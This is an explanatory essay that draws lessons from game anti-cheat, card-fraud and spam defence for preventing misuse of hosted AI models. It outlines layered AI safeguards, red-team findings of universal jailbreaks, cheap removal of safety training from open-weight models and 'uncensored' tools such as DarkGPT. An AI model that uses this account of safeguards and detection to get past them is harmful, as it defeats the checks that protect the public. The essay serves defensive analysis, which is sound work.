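# Lessons from Anti-Cheat, Payment Fraud and Spam Defence for Preventing AI Misuse

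## How cheating, card fraud, spam and AI misuse work and are fought

Game companies, card networks and email providers have defended their services against cheating, payment fraud and spam for decades. Companies that host AI models, running them on their own computers and answering requests over the internet, took up similar work much more recently. Most of their users want help with code, schoolwork or letters, but a few want help breaking into a hospital network or growing a pathogen. The companies have to avoid helping those few while still serving everyone else.

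The opponent in each case is an adaptive adversary, an attacker who watches how a defence behaves and changes method to get round it. Floods and worn-out parts don't adapt, so methods for guarding against accidents work poorly against such attackers. Defenders rely on prevention and detection. Prevention stops an abusive act before it has any effect, as when a bank declines a payment. Detection finds the act during or after the event, and the defender then acts against whoever did it, typically by closing the account. The same software often serves both purposes. A classifier, which is a model that scores an input, an output or an account as likely abusive or harmless, can block a message immediately or flag the sender for someone to review later.

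### Games

In an online shooter, the company's server keeps the players in sync, while each player's computer draws the scene. To draw it in time, the computer often needs to know where opponents are before they come into view. A wallhack is a program that shows the cheater those hidden positions through the walls. An aimbot uses the same kind of information to aim faster and more accurately than a person can. Cheaters usually buy these programs and run them on their own computers, which they can alter at will, so neither program needs to break into the game company's systems. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) treats the cheater's control of the computer as the core vulnerability of online gaming.

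One response is to install anti-cheat software on the player's machine. User-level anti-cheat software runs with the permissions of an ordinary application. It looks for known cheat programs and compares the game's files with stored fingerprints of the originals. A cheat can hide from it by running in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and hardware. So game companies moved their anti-cheat software into the kernel too. Vanguard, which protects the shooter *Valorant*, starts with the computer so that it is running before a cheat can load.

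Kernel-level guards do give some extra protection. Alangari and Alharbi describe a test in which researchers attacked 11 popular shooters and battle-royale games with injected code, patched code and hidden drivers. Only *Valorant* and *Fortnite*, which combine kernel-level guards with checks on the server, consistently stopped or caught most of the attacks. Games with only user-level guards let many of the kernel-level attacks through. But kernel guards are intrusive because they can read everything on the machine, and one evaluation in the review found that Vanguard and a rival product behave much like rootkits, malware that also hides in the kernel. Kernel guards can also be bypassed, along with the other protections, by add-on hardware that reads the computer's memory directly, according to a technical post quoted by OSnews.

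The other response is to stop trusting the player's machine. The review's simplest example is a toy number-guessing game in which the player's computer worked out who had won each battle and reported the result. A cheater could win by altering or replaying a single packet of data, until the developer had the server recompute every result. A server can also hold back the positions of opponents whom the player cannot yet see, so a wallhack has nothing to reveal. Doing this work on the server takes computing power and adds delay, which fast games tolerate poorly. It also does much less against aimbots, because an aimbot sends only moves that a very good player could have made. To catch them, the server has to use statistics to look for aim that snaps to the target too perfectly, too often.

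When a company catches a player cheating, it usually closes the account. The player loses the account's rank, its purchased items and sometimes the game itself. Because the player can open another account, some anti-cheat programs also record hardware identifiers so that the company can recognise the computer if it is used again.

### Card payments

When a shopper buys an $80 pair of shoes online, they type a card number into the merchant's checkout page. The merchant sends the details to its acquiring bank, which handles its card payments. The acquiring bank passes the request to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, which routes it to the issuing bank, the one that gave the shopper the card. The issuing bank checks that the account is open and has enough credit, scores the purchase for fraud risk, and sends an approval or refusal back along the same route. This takes a second or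 two, and no money has moved yet. Over the next few days, the issuing bank pays the acquiring bank through the network, and the acquiring bank pays the merchant. The banks and the network keep a small share.

Now suppose a thief typed in the number. The real cardholder spots the $80 on a statement some weeks later and disputes it. The issuing bank refunds the cardholder and starts a chargeback, which reverses the payment. The acquiring bank has to return the money, and takes it from the merchant. The merchant has lost the shoes and the $80, and usually also owes a fee.

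Cardholders seldom lose much. US federal law caps their liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50, and the large card networks' rules generally reduce it to zero. Which business bears the loss depends on how the purchase was made. In a shop, the issuing bank generally bears the loss from a counterfeit card if the merchant used a chip reader, and the merchant bears it if not. Online, the merchant normally bears the loss, but it normally moves to the issuing bank if that bank confirmed the shopper's identity during the purchase, for instance with a code sent to a phone.

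These rules give somebody with money at stake a reason to pay for the defence. They also produce a record, because every chargeback marks a particular approved payment as probably bad, though rather late. AI companies have no close equivalent. The victim of a computer break-in seldom learns whether the attacker used a model, or which one, and no standing rule makes the company that hosted the model pay for the damage.

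### Spam

Because email has no postage, a spammer with a list of addresses and a program to work through it can send one more message for almost nothing, while the receiving side pays for storage and filtering and spends attention on the message. A campaign can therefore make money even if hardly anyone buys. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering*, a paper from the early 2000s, gives a sense of the resulting proportions. An archive that one recipient kept through 2002 took in about 146 spam messages a week, while Fawcett himself was saving about 12 legitimate messages a week.

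A mail provider can judge a message by its sender before reading any of it. Sender reputation is the provider's record of past mail from an internet address or domain, including how often recipients complained and how many messages went to addresses that don't exist. The provider can reject mail from a sender with a bad record and accept mail from an unknown sender slowly. For this to work, it must know who really sent the message, so domain owners publish lists of the servers that may send on their behalf and add cryptographic signatures to their mail.

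Spammers can respond by sending from someone else's machine. Fawcett recounts that in 2002 many unprotected mail relays came online in Asia, mainly in Korea and China, and spam surged through them. Some internet providers briefly blocked all email from certain Asian countries, which stopped legitimate email as well as spam.

Content filters classify messages by their text. The first ones looked for stock subject lines, then for telltale words in the body. Later ones learned from examples how strongly each word indicates spam. Spammers responded by putting stray punctuation inside the telltale words or splitting them with invisible formatting code, so that people could still read them but filters could not detect them. Filter writers stripped out these insertions and began to count them as evidence of spam. Spammers then padded their messages with ordinary English words to skew the word statistics.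 Fawcett expected this contest to continue indefinitely, with evasion of any new filter "just a matter of time". It has continued, though large providers now keep most spam out of the inbox.

### Hosted AI models

AI companies use the term safeguards for any measures that make a model harder to misuse. One of the fuller public accounts of them is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that the company published with the model in September. Suppose a user asks Astra to find a security hole in server software and write a program that exploits it. The layers of safeguards apply to the request in roughly the following order, though they overlap somewhat in time.

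The model's behaviour depends partly on whose account it is. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive security capabilities for people in its trusted-access programme, where individuals verify their identity and organisations apply for their teams. For accounts that OpenAI already rates as higher risk, the model refuses most "dual-use" requests (those with both honest and harmful uses), even where it would help an ordinary user.

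A fast classifier then flags any material on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity for closer inspection, regardless of whether it is harmful. The request for an exploit is clearly about cybersecurity, so the classifier flags it.

The next layer is the model itself, which OpenAI has trained to refuse prohibited requests. Attackers try to get past this training with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. With every other layer switched off, Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cybersecurity prompts that automated attackers had written as jailbreaks. Its predecessor refused 59%, but Astra still let through about one in twelve.

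If the model begins to answer, further checks run while it writes. In higher-risk uses, classifiers monitor the numerical activity inside the model for patterns that tend to precede harmful content. When they detect one, the system pauses the text before it reaches the user until a separate check determines whether to block it. If the topic classifier has flagged the conversation, a slower model trained to reason about safety compares the response with a written list of threats and blocks any response in a high-risk category.

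Finally, accounts that cross a risk threshold go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. Repeated attempts to chain exploits together can count against a user. OpenAI may respond with extra monitoring, tighter blocking, an invitation to apply for trusted access, or a ban. When requests reach the model through another company's product, that company can attach an identifier for each of its users, so OpenAI can act against one abuser without cutting off the whole business.

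Other laboratories use much the same measures. Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring for its Claude Fable 5 model, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on training, safeguards at the time of use, account enforcement and trusted access. The laboratories differ in what they do when they block a request. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic can also steer a reply by giving the model added instructions mid-conversation.

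Defences in all four fields divide into prevention and detection. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, a guide for policymakers from the GPT-4 period, classes training and filters as prevention. It separates them from restrictions based on monitoring, where a company responds to a first attempt at misuse by limiting what that user can do next. Prevention and detection also help each other. Blocking a request prevents harm and gives the company information about the account that sent it.

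### Who controls the machine

The main structural difference between game cheating and AI misuse is whose computer the product runs on. Because a game runs on the attacker's computer, a cheat developer can search its memory, take the anti-cheat program apart and test new versions of the cheat against it in private. With a hosted model, which runs on the defender's computer, the attacker cannot inspect the model or its classifiers and has to run every experiment through an account on the company's servers, where the company can see it. Banks and mail providers are in an intermediate position. They make their decisions on their own machines, but all they know about the other party comes from a short payment message or an email.

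An AI provider can see every request and still miss misuse. OpenAI warns that a user can assemble a harmful project from individually permissible steps spread over several sessions, accounts and tools. The provider also has to keep records long enough for someone to connect those steps. OpenAI has promised some customers not to retain their data, whereas Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for Fable 5, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

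Intent is also harder to judge in AI misuse than in cheating. A wallhack has no honest use in a competitive match, so finding one more or less proves cheating. A request to find a security hole is much weaker evidence of misuse, because defenders routinely make the same request. In Anthropic's account, attackers and defenders differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Control of the machine helps only a little in establishing that, and judging intent may well be the harder half of the problem.

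Defenders also lose control of a model once its developer releases it as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it without supervision. Clifford points out that users of such models can often disable filters by changing a few lines of code, and cites a study in which researchers undid the safety training of several Llama models, Meta's open-weight family, for under $200 each. The prices are old, but people who run a model on their own computers still control the software, as game cheaters always have.

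### What counts as an advantage

None of these fields has eliminated abuse, and AI companies do not expect to. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, which work on most requests in a prohibited area, in every round of testing the safeguards on an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) records that the testers often needed only hours, though they could see far more of the defences than a real attacker can. Two months later, four private firms testing Astra found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The results are only loosely comparable because the testers used different criteria, and OpenAI still thinks it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this kind. Anthropic also thinks full robustness is probably impossible and aims to make successful jailbreaks very hard to produce.

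A defender's "advantage" therefore means only that abuse stays rare and takes a lot of effort or money. OpenAI's reasoning about cyberattacks shows how the effort required can protect on its own. A serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If the attacker needs a new jailbreak for each one, the attack takes far more work and the model's help gets worse. A universal jailbreak removes most of that extra work, so OpenAI worries about it far more than about a trick that works once.

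## What attackers earn and what defences cost them

Anyone who abuses a service for money has to earn back what the defences cost them. Take a fraudster who uses an account until the company bans it and then gets another. The profit on each account is:

profit = (value per day × days before the ban) − replacement cost

The replacement cost is the money and time a banned attacker must spend to get working access again. Suppose an account earns $2 a day and a new one costs $5. If the company takes ten days to ban the account, the attacker earns $20 and keeps $15 after buying a replacement. If it takes two days, the attacker earns $4 and loses $1. The attacker breaks even when the ban takes 2.5 days, which is the replacement cost divided by the account's daily earnings.

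The company can push the fraudster below break-even by banning accounts faster, making new ones more expensive or reducing what an account earns each day. Doubling the replacement cost from $5 to $10 raises the break-even account life to five days, and so does halving the daily earnings from $2 to $1. Each halving of an account's life reduces the fraudster's daily profit by more than the last. At the original cost and earnings, the fraudster keeps $1.50 a day after paying for replacements if accounts last ten days, $1 if they last five and nothing if they last 2.5.

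The formula leaves out the fraudster's upfront costs, such as software to run the scheme. If these total $3,000, the fraudster needs 200 accounts to recover them at a profit of $15 per account, or 600 at $5. A defence that breaks the software makes the fraudster pay for it again.

The numbers also have to be averages over every account, including those the company bans within an hour. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley states the general condition that an attacker's average gain must exceed the average cost. The averages cover failed attacks as well as successful ones, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into cash.

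### The market for game cheats

Some of the best evidence that defences change these sums comes from games. Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Anti-Cheat*, studied 80 websites that sell cheats, mostly hosted in Europe and North America. They started with about 20 sites from Google searches, then used a web-traffic service to find similar sites until they found no new ones. They kept only sites with more than 5,000 visits a month and left out Chinese and Korean ones. The sites look like ordinary online shops, with customer reviews and card payments, and most have a status page listing which cheats currently work. Subscriptions typically cost $10 to $240 a month.

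The sellers publish no financial accounts, so the team estimated each site's revenue by multiplying its monthly visits by its average monthly price and the share of visitors who buy. They assumed a share of 0.7% to 4%, a general range for e-commerce. The busiest site they list had about 510,000 visits a month and an average price of $13.80, which gives $49,000 to $281,000 a month. The estimated combined revenue of all 80 sites is $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year, from 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month.

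That range is wide and may still be too low. Payment records from a lawsuit showed that one seller, Veteran Cheats, sold 5,848 cheats for the game *Destiny 2* in 19 months, while the team's method gave an estimate of at most 3,699. A count of customers in another seller's chat server fell inside the estimated range. *Watching the Watchers*, a later talk by Collins, Muench and Chothia, put the top sites' earnings at about $5 million a year, again based on web traffic.

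To find out whether stronger defences raise prices, the team ran 14 tests on 11 competitive shooters. They altered game files, injected code in several ways, attached debugging tools and tried to load their own code into the kernel. They also noted whether a game could ban the computer as well as the account. They ran the tests in each game's menu and during live play, where they gave the anti-cheat software two full matches to react.

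The team then ranked the games, giving credit for severe punishments as well as for attacks stopped. *Valorant* and *Fortnite* ranked highest, as they did in the test Alangari and Alharbi describe, which is probably the same one. *Overwatch 2* ranked above two games with kernel-level guards, although its own guard runs at user level. It bans players for lighter offences than other games and requires a new phone number for each account, which adds to the cost of replacing a banned account.

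The team took cheat prices from 21 of the sites and averaged them for each game. The correlation between the strength of a game's anti-cheat software and the price of its cheats was 0.948, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The number of players made almost no difference to the price.

The team also measured uptime, the share of time a cheat works, by recording the status pages of nine sites over 37 days. *Valorant* cheats were up 50% of the time on average, *Fortnite* cheats 69.8% and *Counter-Strike 2* cheats 86.2%. Cheats for *Battlefield 1*, which has almost no protection on the player's machine, were up 98% of the time. Across all the games, the correlation between anti-cheat strength and uptime was -0.765. Updates caused some of the outages. After one update to *The Finals*, half of the cheats the team was monitoring for the game went down within a day.

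Downtime makes a cheat more expensive than its listed price. A $60 monthly subscription that works half the time costs $4 for each day it works. With 86.2% uptime, it costs about $2.30.

There are several reasons for caution about these correlations:

- **The sample is small.** By the usual approximation, 11 games leave the true uptime correlation anywhere from about -0.3 to -0.9. The price correlation holds up better and would probably stay above 0.8.
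- **The strength scores are partly a judgement.** The team sorted the games into divisions, ranked them within each division and converted the ranks to numbers between 0.1 and 0.9.
- **The tests left out checks on the server.** *Battlefield 1* seems to rely mostly on these, and *Counter-Strike 2* reportedly uses them too, so both may be better defended than their ranks suggest.
- **The uptime figures come from the sellers,** who have a reason to flatter their products.

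The likelier explanation for the higher prices is that cheats for well-defended games cost more to build and maintain, since those cheats also break more often. But strong defences and high prices might both arise because a game's players care a great deal about winning. Those players may pay more for cheats, and the company may spend more on stopping cheats. The study did not measure whether higher prices lead fewer people to cheat. Cheats were on sale for all 11 games, and the nine monitored sites had more of them for *Fortnite* than for any other game.

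### What a spam campaign earned

Cheat prices show what attackers pay, but their earnings are usually harder to observe. In spring 2008, a group of computer scientists measured them for spam by infiltrating Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely). Storm's operators sent their instructions through intermediate machines, and the researchers ran a few of those. This let them change the links in outgoing spam to point to a copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. The copy worked normally until checkout, where it showed an error message, so nobody paid.

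In 26 days, Storm addressed almost 350 million of these altered emails. Mail servers accepted roughly a quarter of them, and spam filters caught many of the rest. The site had 10,522 visits from real people, and 28 visitors tried to buy something, at an average of nearly $100. Those purchases would have totalled $2,731.88, or about $8 per million emails. Spammers for hire reportedly charged a little under $80 per million, so an advertiser paying that rate would have lost about 90% of what it spent.

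Storm kept sending the emails anyway. The researchers' best explanation was that the botnet's operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves, so they paid only to build and maintain the botnet. They estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the network, which suggests total revenue of about $7,000 a day, and $3.5 million a year if the campaign never paused. The pharmacy would probably have taken around half.

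The estimate is uncertain because it is based on 28 attempted purchases, and other campaigns may have done much better or worse. But if the estimate is roughly right, the spammers could afford little extra cost. A filter that halved the number of emails getting through would have roughly halved their revenue without reducing the cost of running the botnet.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

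Some people use their dog's name as a password, so an attacker who learned the name could occasionally get into a bank account. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Florêncio and Herley, gives this as an example of an attack that can work but isn't profitable. Learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. This helps explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year, even though many ignore security advice.

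In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley points out that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. A thief with a stolen password therefore also needs a money mule, who accepts the transfer and sends the money on in a way the bank can't reverse. A mule can be used for only one or two transfers, and Herley thinks the shortage of mules explains why stolen bank credentials reportedly sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

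Choosing the victims can be expensive too. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, works out when it pays to attack everyone. Suppose that a share d of the population would fall for the attack. Each of them brings the attacker a net gain of G, and each failed attempt costs C. The average return per person is d × G − (1 − d) × C, which is positive only if:

d > C / (G + C)

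If one person in a hundred would fall for a scam, targeting everyone is profitable only if the gain from a success is more than 99 times the cost of a failed attempt. Otherwise the attacker has to pick out the promising targets.

The scam in Herley's title offers a share of a fortune to anyone who first sends some money. The opening email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence. The scammer loses most on people who correspond for a while and then realise it is a scam. Of the scam emails on one website that collects them, 51% mentioned Nigeria and 34% mentioned other West African countries, although "Nigerian scam" was already a common phrase. Herley argues that the far-fetched story helps the scammer because it puts off everyone except the most gullible, who are the most likely to pay. He infers this from his model and the wording of the emails, but didn't test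 whether a more plausible email earns less. Scammers may also copy each other.

More generally, Herley's model predicts that as good targets become rarer, successful attacks fall even faster. His example is an attacker who gains nine times as much from a success as he loses on a failed attempt, and who can tell a good target from a bad one 90% of the time. If one person in ten is a good target, the attacker's most profitable strategy succeeds against 8.2% of the population. If one in a hundred is, it succeeds against only 0.34%. A tenfold drop in good targets cuts successful attacks 24-fold because the attacker must also pass over many good targets to avoid wasting effort on bad ones. Defenders can produce the same effect with decoys, such as fake victims who answer scam emails and never pay.

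Variety among targets also protects them. In Herley's analysis, splitting one vulnerable group into 20 smaller groups that each require a different attack reduces the number of victims about 17-fold. Some game companies now create such variety on purpose. Collins and colleagues describe a system that gives each player's copy of a game its own memory layout and encryption keys, and changes them from time to time. A cheat developer then has to build a separate cheat for each copy, or a much more complicated one that adapts. Universal jailbreaks worry AI companies because they remove this protection.

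Allodi, Massacci and Williams argue in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that high development costs also lead mass attackers to delay creating new exploits. Their model predicts that these attackers will mostly use one weakness per software version, prefer weaknesses that are easy to exploit and be slow to take up new ones. Data on real mass attacks supported these predictions.

### How AI changes the sum

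Much of this protection depends on human effort being expensive. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that large language models are removing that protection. They calculate the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and writing the exploit. Because that upfront cost is high, criminals have mostly attacked popular software and treated every victim alike. Ordinary ransomware, for example, encrypts whatever files it finds and demands a payment to unlock them. A language model could instead read each victim's messages and look for a secret the victim would pay to protect.

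The team tested part of this on half a million emails from Enron, the failed energy company. A conventional scanning tool found a little over 300 passwords, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were real. A language model found more than 600, and over 95% of its finds were real. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run, while even the most cost-efficient models cost roughly $60 to $100. The team estimated that the model justified its extra cost if a password was worth more than 40 cents. Prices were also falling quickly, and one small model was already more precise than the original GPT-4 at a hundredth of the price.

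Herley's condition shows roughly how much difference cheaper labour could make. Suppose a scam nets $100 from each person who falls for it, and each failed attempt costs $20 of somebody's time. The scammer can profit from attacking everyone only if more than one person in six falls for it. If a model does the same work for 20 cents, that threshold drops to about one in 500.

A more capable model can also increase how much an attacker earns from an account each day. If a $5 account goes from earning $2 a day to $20, the attacker breaks even in six hours instead of 2.5 days. A company that releases a stronger model may therefore have to ban abusers faster, or make accounts harder to replace, to keep abuse as unprofitable as before.

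So far, criminals seem to have gained less from AI than these sums might suggest. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found that AI had mainly helped businesses that were already highly automated, such as search-engine fraud, social-media bots and some romance scams. Beginners got little from AI coding tools compared with the ready-made attack scripts already in circulation. Most criminals who adopted AI used mainstream products, and the team found encouraging evidence that these products' safeguards were limiting new kinds of harm. But the study concentrates on the ordinary criminal underground, not states or serious organised crime, and it came out in March 2026, before models such as GPT-6 Astra.

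Reliable figures on what criminals pay for AI access are scarce, so outsiders struggle to estimate the profit from AI misuse. AI companies can make better estimates because they can see what abusers spend on their models. That spending is a rough lower limit on what the access is worth to an abuser, unless they are using a stolen card or somebody else's account.

Free alternatives limit what an abuser will pay. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) covers 16,106 listings from three underground forums, where skilled users shared instructions for running "uncensored" open-weight models on their own computers as an alternative to the AI services that criminals sell. One user posted a script for a tool called DarkGPT, built on several such models, that would write malicious code without refusing. Somebody who can run DarkGPT at home has reason to pay for a hosted model only if it does the job better.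 The value per day in the formula is therefore the hosted model's advantage over the best free substitute. That advantage will shrink if open-weight models catch up.

### Attackers who do not need a profit

Some people who misuse AI aren't trying to make money. In Herley's model, an attacker who has infinite resources and places infinite value on each target doesn't need to break even and will attack everyone. Carlini and colleagues analyse only criminals who want money, partly because states that attempt sophisticated attacks already have all the resources they need. They also thought it unlikely that the models of early 2025 would help states much. That judgement is now out of date, because models have become far better at finding and exploiting security holes.

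Someone who wants to release a pathogen out of conviction doesn't expect a financial return either. Raising the price of an account from $5 to $50 is unlikely to put them off, but they might still run out of money. Herley gives an example of how this can happen even when an attack would pay on average. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and each costs $20, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 attempts, costing $20,000 in total, will all fail. A lone extremist with modest savings may have to give up well before that, while an intelligence service can carry on. Defenders therefore need to consider what an attacker can afford as well as what the attacker hopes to gain. An extremist may also lack the skill or time to get past the safeguards.

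Bans also work differently on these attackers. A serious cyberattack takes many exchanges with a model, so losing accounts can at least slow a state's hackers. Someone who needs a single piece of dangerous information may get it in the first session, and a ban the next day would not undo the harm, however much a new account costs.

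## When to block abuse and when to detect it afterwards

To block an abusive act, a defender has to judge it before it takes effect, often on thin evidence, and some of those judgements will go against honest users. The alternative is to let doubtful acts through and deal with the abusers later. That is reasonable if people can live with whatever the abusers do in the meantime, which depends on four questions:

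1. How much harm does one successful act do?
2. Can anyone undo the harm?
3. How many successful acts does the attacker need?
4. Can the defender identify the attacker well enough to keep them out after a ban?

Detection is usually enough when the harm is small or reversible. When the harm is large and permanent, detection is enough only if the attacker needs many successes and can't return under another name. Otherwise the defender has to block the act and accept that this will also hinder some honest users. A cheater in a single match does little damage, and the game company can repair some of it. Someone seeking instructions for growing a pathogen may need only a few good answers, and the defender can't take them back.

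### The odds of succeeding before a ban

Some simple arithmetic shows why the number of acts matters so much. Suppose each attempt has a chance s of succeeding and, independently, a chance d of detection, and the first detection stops the attacker for good. With probability d, the defender detects the attempt. With probability s(1 − d), it succeeds unnoticed. Otherwise it fails unnoticed, and the attacker tries again with the same odds as before. These unnoticed failures only cause delay, so the chance that an unnoticed success comes before the first detection is:

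s(1 − d) / (d + s(1 − d))

After a success the attacker faces the same odds again, so the chance of k successes before the first detection is:

[s(1 − d) / (d + s(1 − d))]^k

If s and d are both 5%, the attacker has a 49% chance of succeeding once before being detected, a 24% chance of succeeding twice, and about a 0.08% chance of succeeding ten times. Even this weak detector therefore stops almost all attackers who need ten answers, but only about half of those who need one.

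To cut an attacker's chance of succeeding even once to 1% through detection alone, the defender would have to catch 83% of attempts. The defender could instead keep detection at 5% and block more attempts, until only about one in 1,900 succeeded. Both are difficult, but there is no easier way to stop an attacker who needs only one success.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but a universal jailbreak that has worked once will probably work again. If an attacker has one that succeeds 90% of the time and the defender detects only 1% of attempts, the chance of ten successes before a detection rises to 89%.

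The formula also applies only if a ban ends the project. An attacker who has saved the code or notes from a banned account can continue from a new one, and is then banned an average of d / (s(1 − d)) times per success. If s and d are both 5%, ten successes take about 210 attempts and lead to about 10.5 bans. At $5 per new account, as in the earlier example, the attacker pays about $53. A project that had one chance in 1,300 of finishing is now almost sure to finish, so cheap new accounts remove nearly all of the protection that detection seemed to give.

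### Undoing the harm

Banks can approve a payment in seconds, on limited evidence, partly because a chargeback can reverse it weeks later. The thief still keeps the goods, but the chargeback shifts the loss from the cardholder, whom it might ruin, to a business that can plan for it.

Riot Games, which makes *Valorant*, does something similar for the victims of cheats. In *Vanguard x VALORANT*, a 2024 post, Chavez, a data engineer on Riot's anti-cheat team, admits that Riot often lets detected cheaters play a few more matches to make its methods harder to work out. Honest opponents lose ranking points in those matches, and in March 2025 Riot began refunding them. According to Riot Games' *VALORANT Patch Notes 10.05*, a player who has lost points to a confirmed cheater within the past week is told the exact refund and receives it after their next competitive match, win or lose. The refund lapses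 if the player doesn't claim it before the current part of the season ends. Refunds are also capped, but Riot had not disclosed the limit when the gaming site Sportskeeda covered the launch.

Riot can also reverse the offender's gains. Riot Games' *Playing Fair* warns that players who manipulate the rankings, for instance by having a stronger player raise their rank, may lose the rank and its rewards. Such measures don't make up for the games already spoiled for other players, but they make a slower ban easier to accept.

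Whether a loss is recoverable can depend on who caused it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) gives the example of a model that wrongly approves a loan. An ordinary borrower may return the money voluntarily, or a court can make them, but a fraudster may already have sent it to a country that won't cooperate.

They use this to work out when a company should use a robust model, one that attackers can't reliably fool. Robust models usually make more ordinary mistakes. In their example, the normal model is right 95% of the time and 1% of its cases are attacks, which always fool it. If a successful attack does no more harm than an ordinary mistake, the robust model is worth using only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%, so the company should give up less than one percentage point of accuracy to stop the attacks. If an attack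 does 100 times as much harm, the company can justify giving up almost 48 points. These figures are only illustrative, because the calculation leaves out the cost of training and assumes that attackers gain no special advantage over the robust version, but they show how quickly the case for prevention grows once a loss is both large and permanent.

An AI company is in a worse position than a bank here, because it can delete a conversation but can't make the user forget the answer or give up a saved copy.

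### Withholding what the attacker wants

Some kinds of prevention don't require the defender to decide who is an abuser. For example, Riot doesn't send a *League of Legends* player's computer the positions of opponents the player can't see. Chamberlain, who led the anti-cheat work on *Valorant*, has described bringing this idea to that game, a fast three-dimensional shooter in which it is much harder to work out who can see whom.

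In Chamberlain's first version, the server drew a straight line from each player's viewpoint to the centre of each opponent and sent the opponent's position only if nothing was in the way. This hid opponents who had only a shoulder showing, while others popped into view too late. He tried ten lines per opponent, which still missed some cases and helped to halve the rate at which the server could update the match. The version that worked uses a table, prepared in advance, that lists which small blocks of the map are visible from which others. Checking the table is far quicker than drawing lines. To allow for network delay, he had also made the server look slightly ahead along each opponent's path, so that the position arrives just before the opponent comes round the corner. The system's share of the server's time for each update fell from half to less than 2%.

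A wallhack still gives cheaters some information, because the server sometimes reveals an opponent a little early. This happens because the table counts two blocks as visible to each other if there is a line of sight between any part of one and any part of the other. Chamberlain claims that the system drastically reduces how long hidden positions are available. The system also created work for the rest of the team. For example, an enemy who started defusing a bomb out of sight would first appear standing in the default pose, so engineers had to build a general way to bring such actions up to date. He thinks this was feasible only because the team started early in the game's development.

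The nearest equivalent for an AI model is to leave dangerous material out of its training data. A jailbreak can't extract material that the model never learned and can't infer from what it did learn. But honest biologists lose a useful tool unless the company offers them a separate model.

### What happened in *League of Legends*

Riot also has unusually good figures from before and after it extended Vanguard, the kernel-level guard it had built for *Valorant*, to *League of Legends* in 2024. The main cheats in *League* are scripts, programs that can make precise clicks faster than a person. In the first half of 2023, more than 10% of games at the high rank of Master had a cheater, according to Riot data reported by the gaming news site Dot Esports. About three months after Vanguard's release in *League*, the pseudonymous Riot developer mirageofpenguins reported in */dev* that one ranked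 game in 200 had a scripter. That figure covers all ranks, so it isn't directly comparable with the one for Master, but the overall rate had fallen below 1% for the first time in nearly four years.

Bots, which play whole games automatically so that their owners can sell the accounts, declined more, from over a million hours of play a day to less than 5,000. This happened because bot operators ran the game on virtual machines (simulated computers, many of which fit on one real one), where Vanguard wouldn't run, and the server refused connections without Vanguard. Some operators then tried simulated Macs, which Riot had not yet covered.

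Detection also improved. Riot measures time-to-action, which is how much an abuser does before the defender acts, by counting the games a cheater plays before a ban. That number fell from more than 45 to fewer than ten. Riot banned over 175,000 accounts for cheating in those three months, but mirageofpenguins credits prevention with a significant part of the immediate fall in scripting. Detection then lowered the rate further by removing cheaters who kept trying. Vanguard also made it risky to read the game's memory, so some cheaters switched to weaker programs that read the screen, and their win rates slipped.

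These are Riot's figures about its own product. They cover a short period and include only the cheaters Riot noticed. The bot figures would be hard to dismiss, though, because bots can't play if they can't connect.

Riot has since started using prevention when it strongly suspects a player of cheating but lacks proof. According to Chavez, it lets these players keep playing if they turn on Windows security features that make cheating harder. An innocent player spends a few minutes changing settings, which is much less unfair than a mistaken ban.

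### A charge that honest senders could not afford

Prevention can also fail because it burdens honest users too much. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that every email carry proof that the sender's computer had solved a puzzle, one that took real computing time to solve but almost none to check. An ordinary sender would hardly notice the delay, but a spammer would not have enough computing time to send millions of messages.

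Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost at most $1 a day to run, including electricity and internet, and that the spammer would want another $1 a day in profit. Spammers were charging around 0.005 cents per message but had once charged as much as 0.1 cents, and advertisers of high-margin goods could afford to pay that again. At the higher price, a spammer makes $2 from 2,000 messages, so each puzzle has to take about 43 seconds to keep a computer from sending that many in a day.

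Spammers would buy fast machines, so the puzzle has to be hard enough to limit a fast machine to 2,000 emails a day. Even the best puzzles of the time took four times as long on a slow computer, which could therefore send only about 500. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, apart from mailing lists, so an average sender with a slow computer would have only about eight times the capacity they need.

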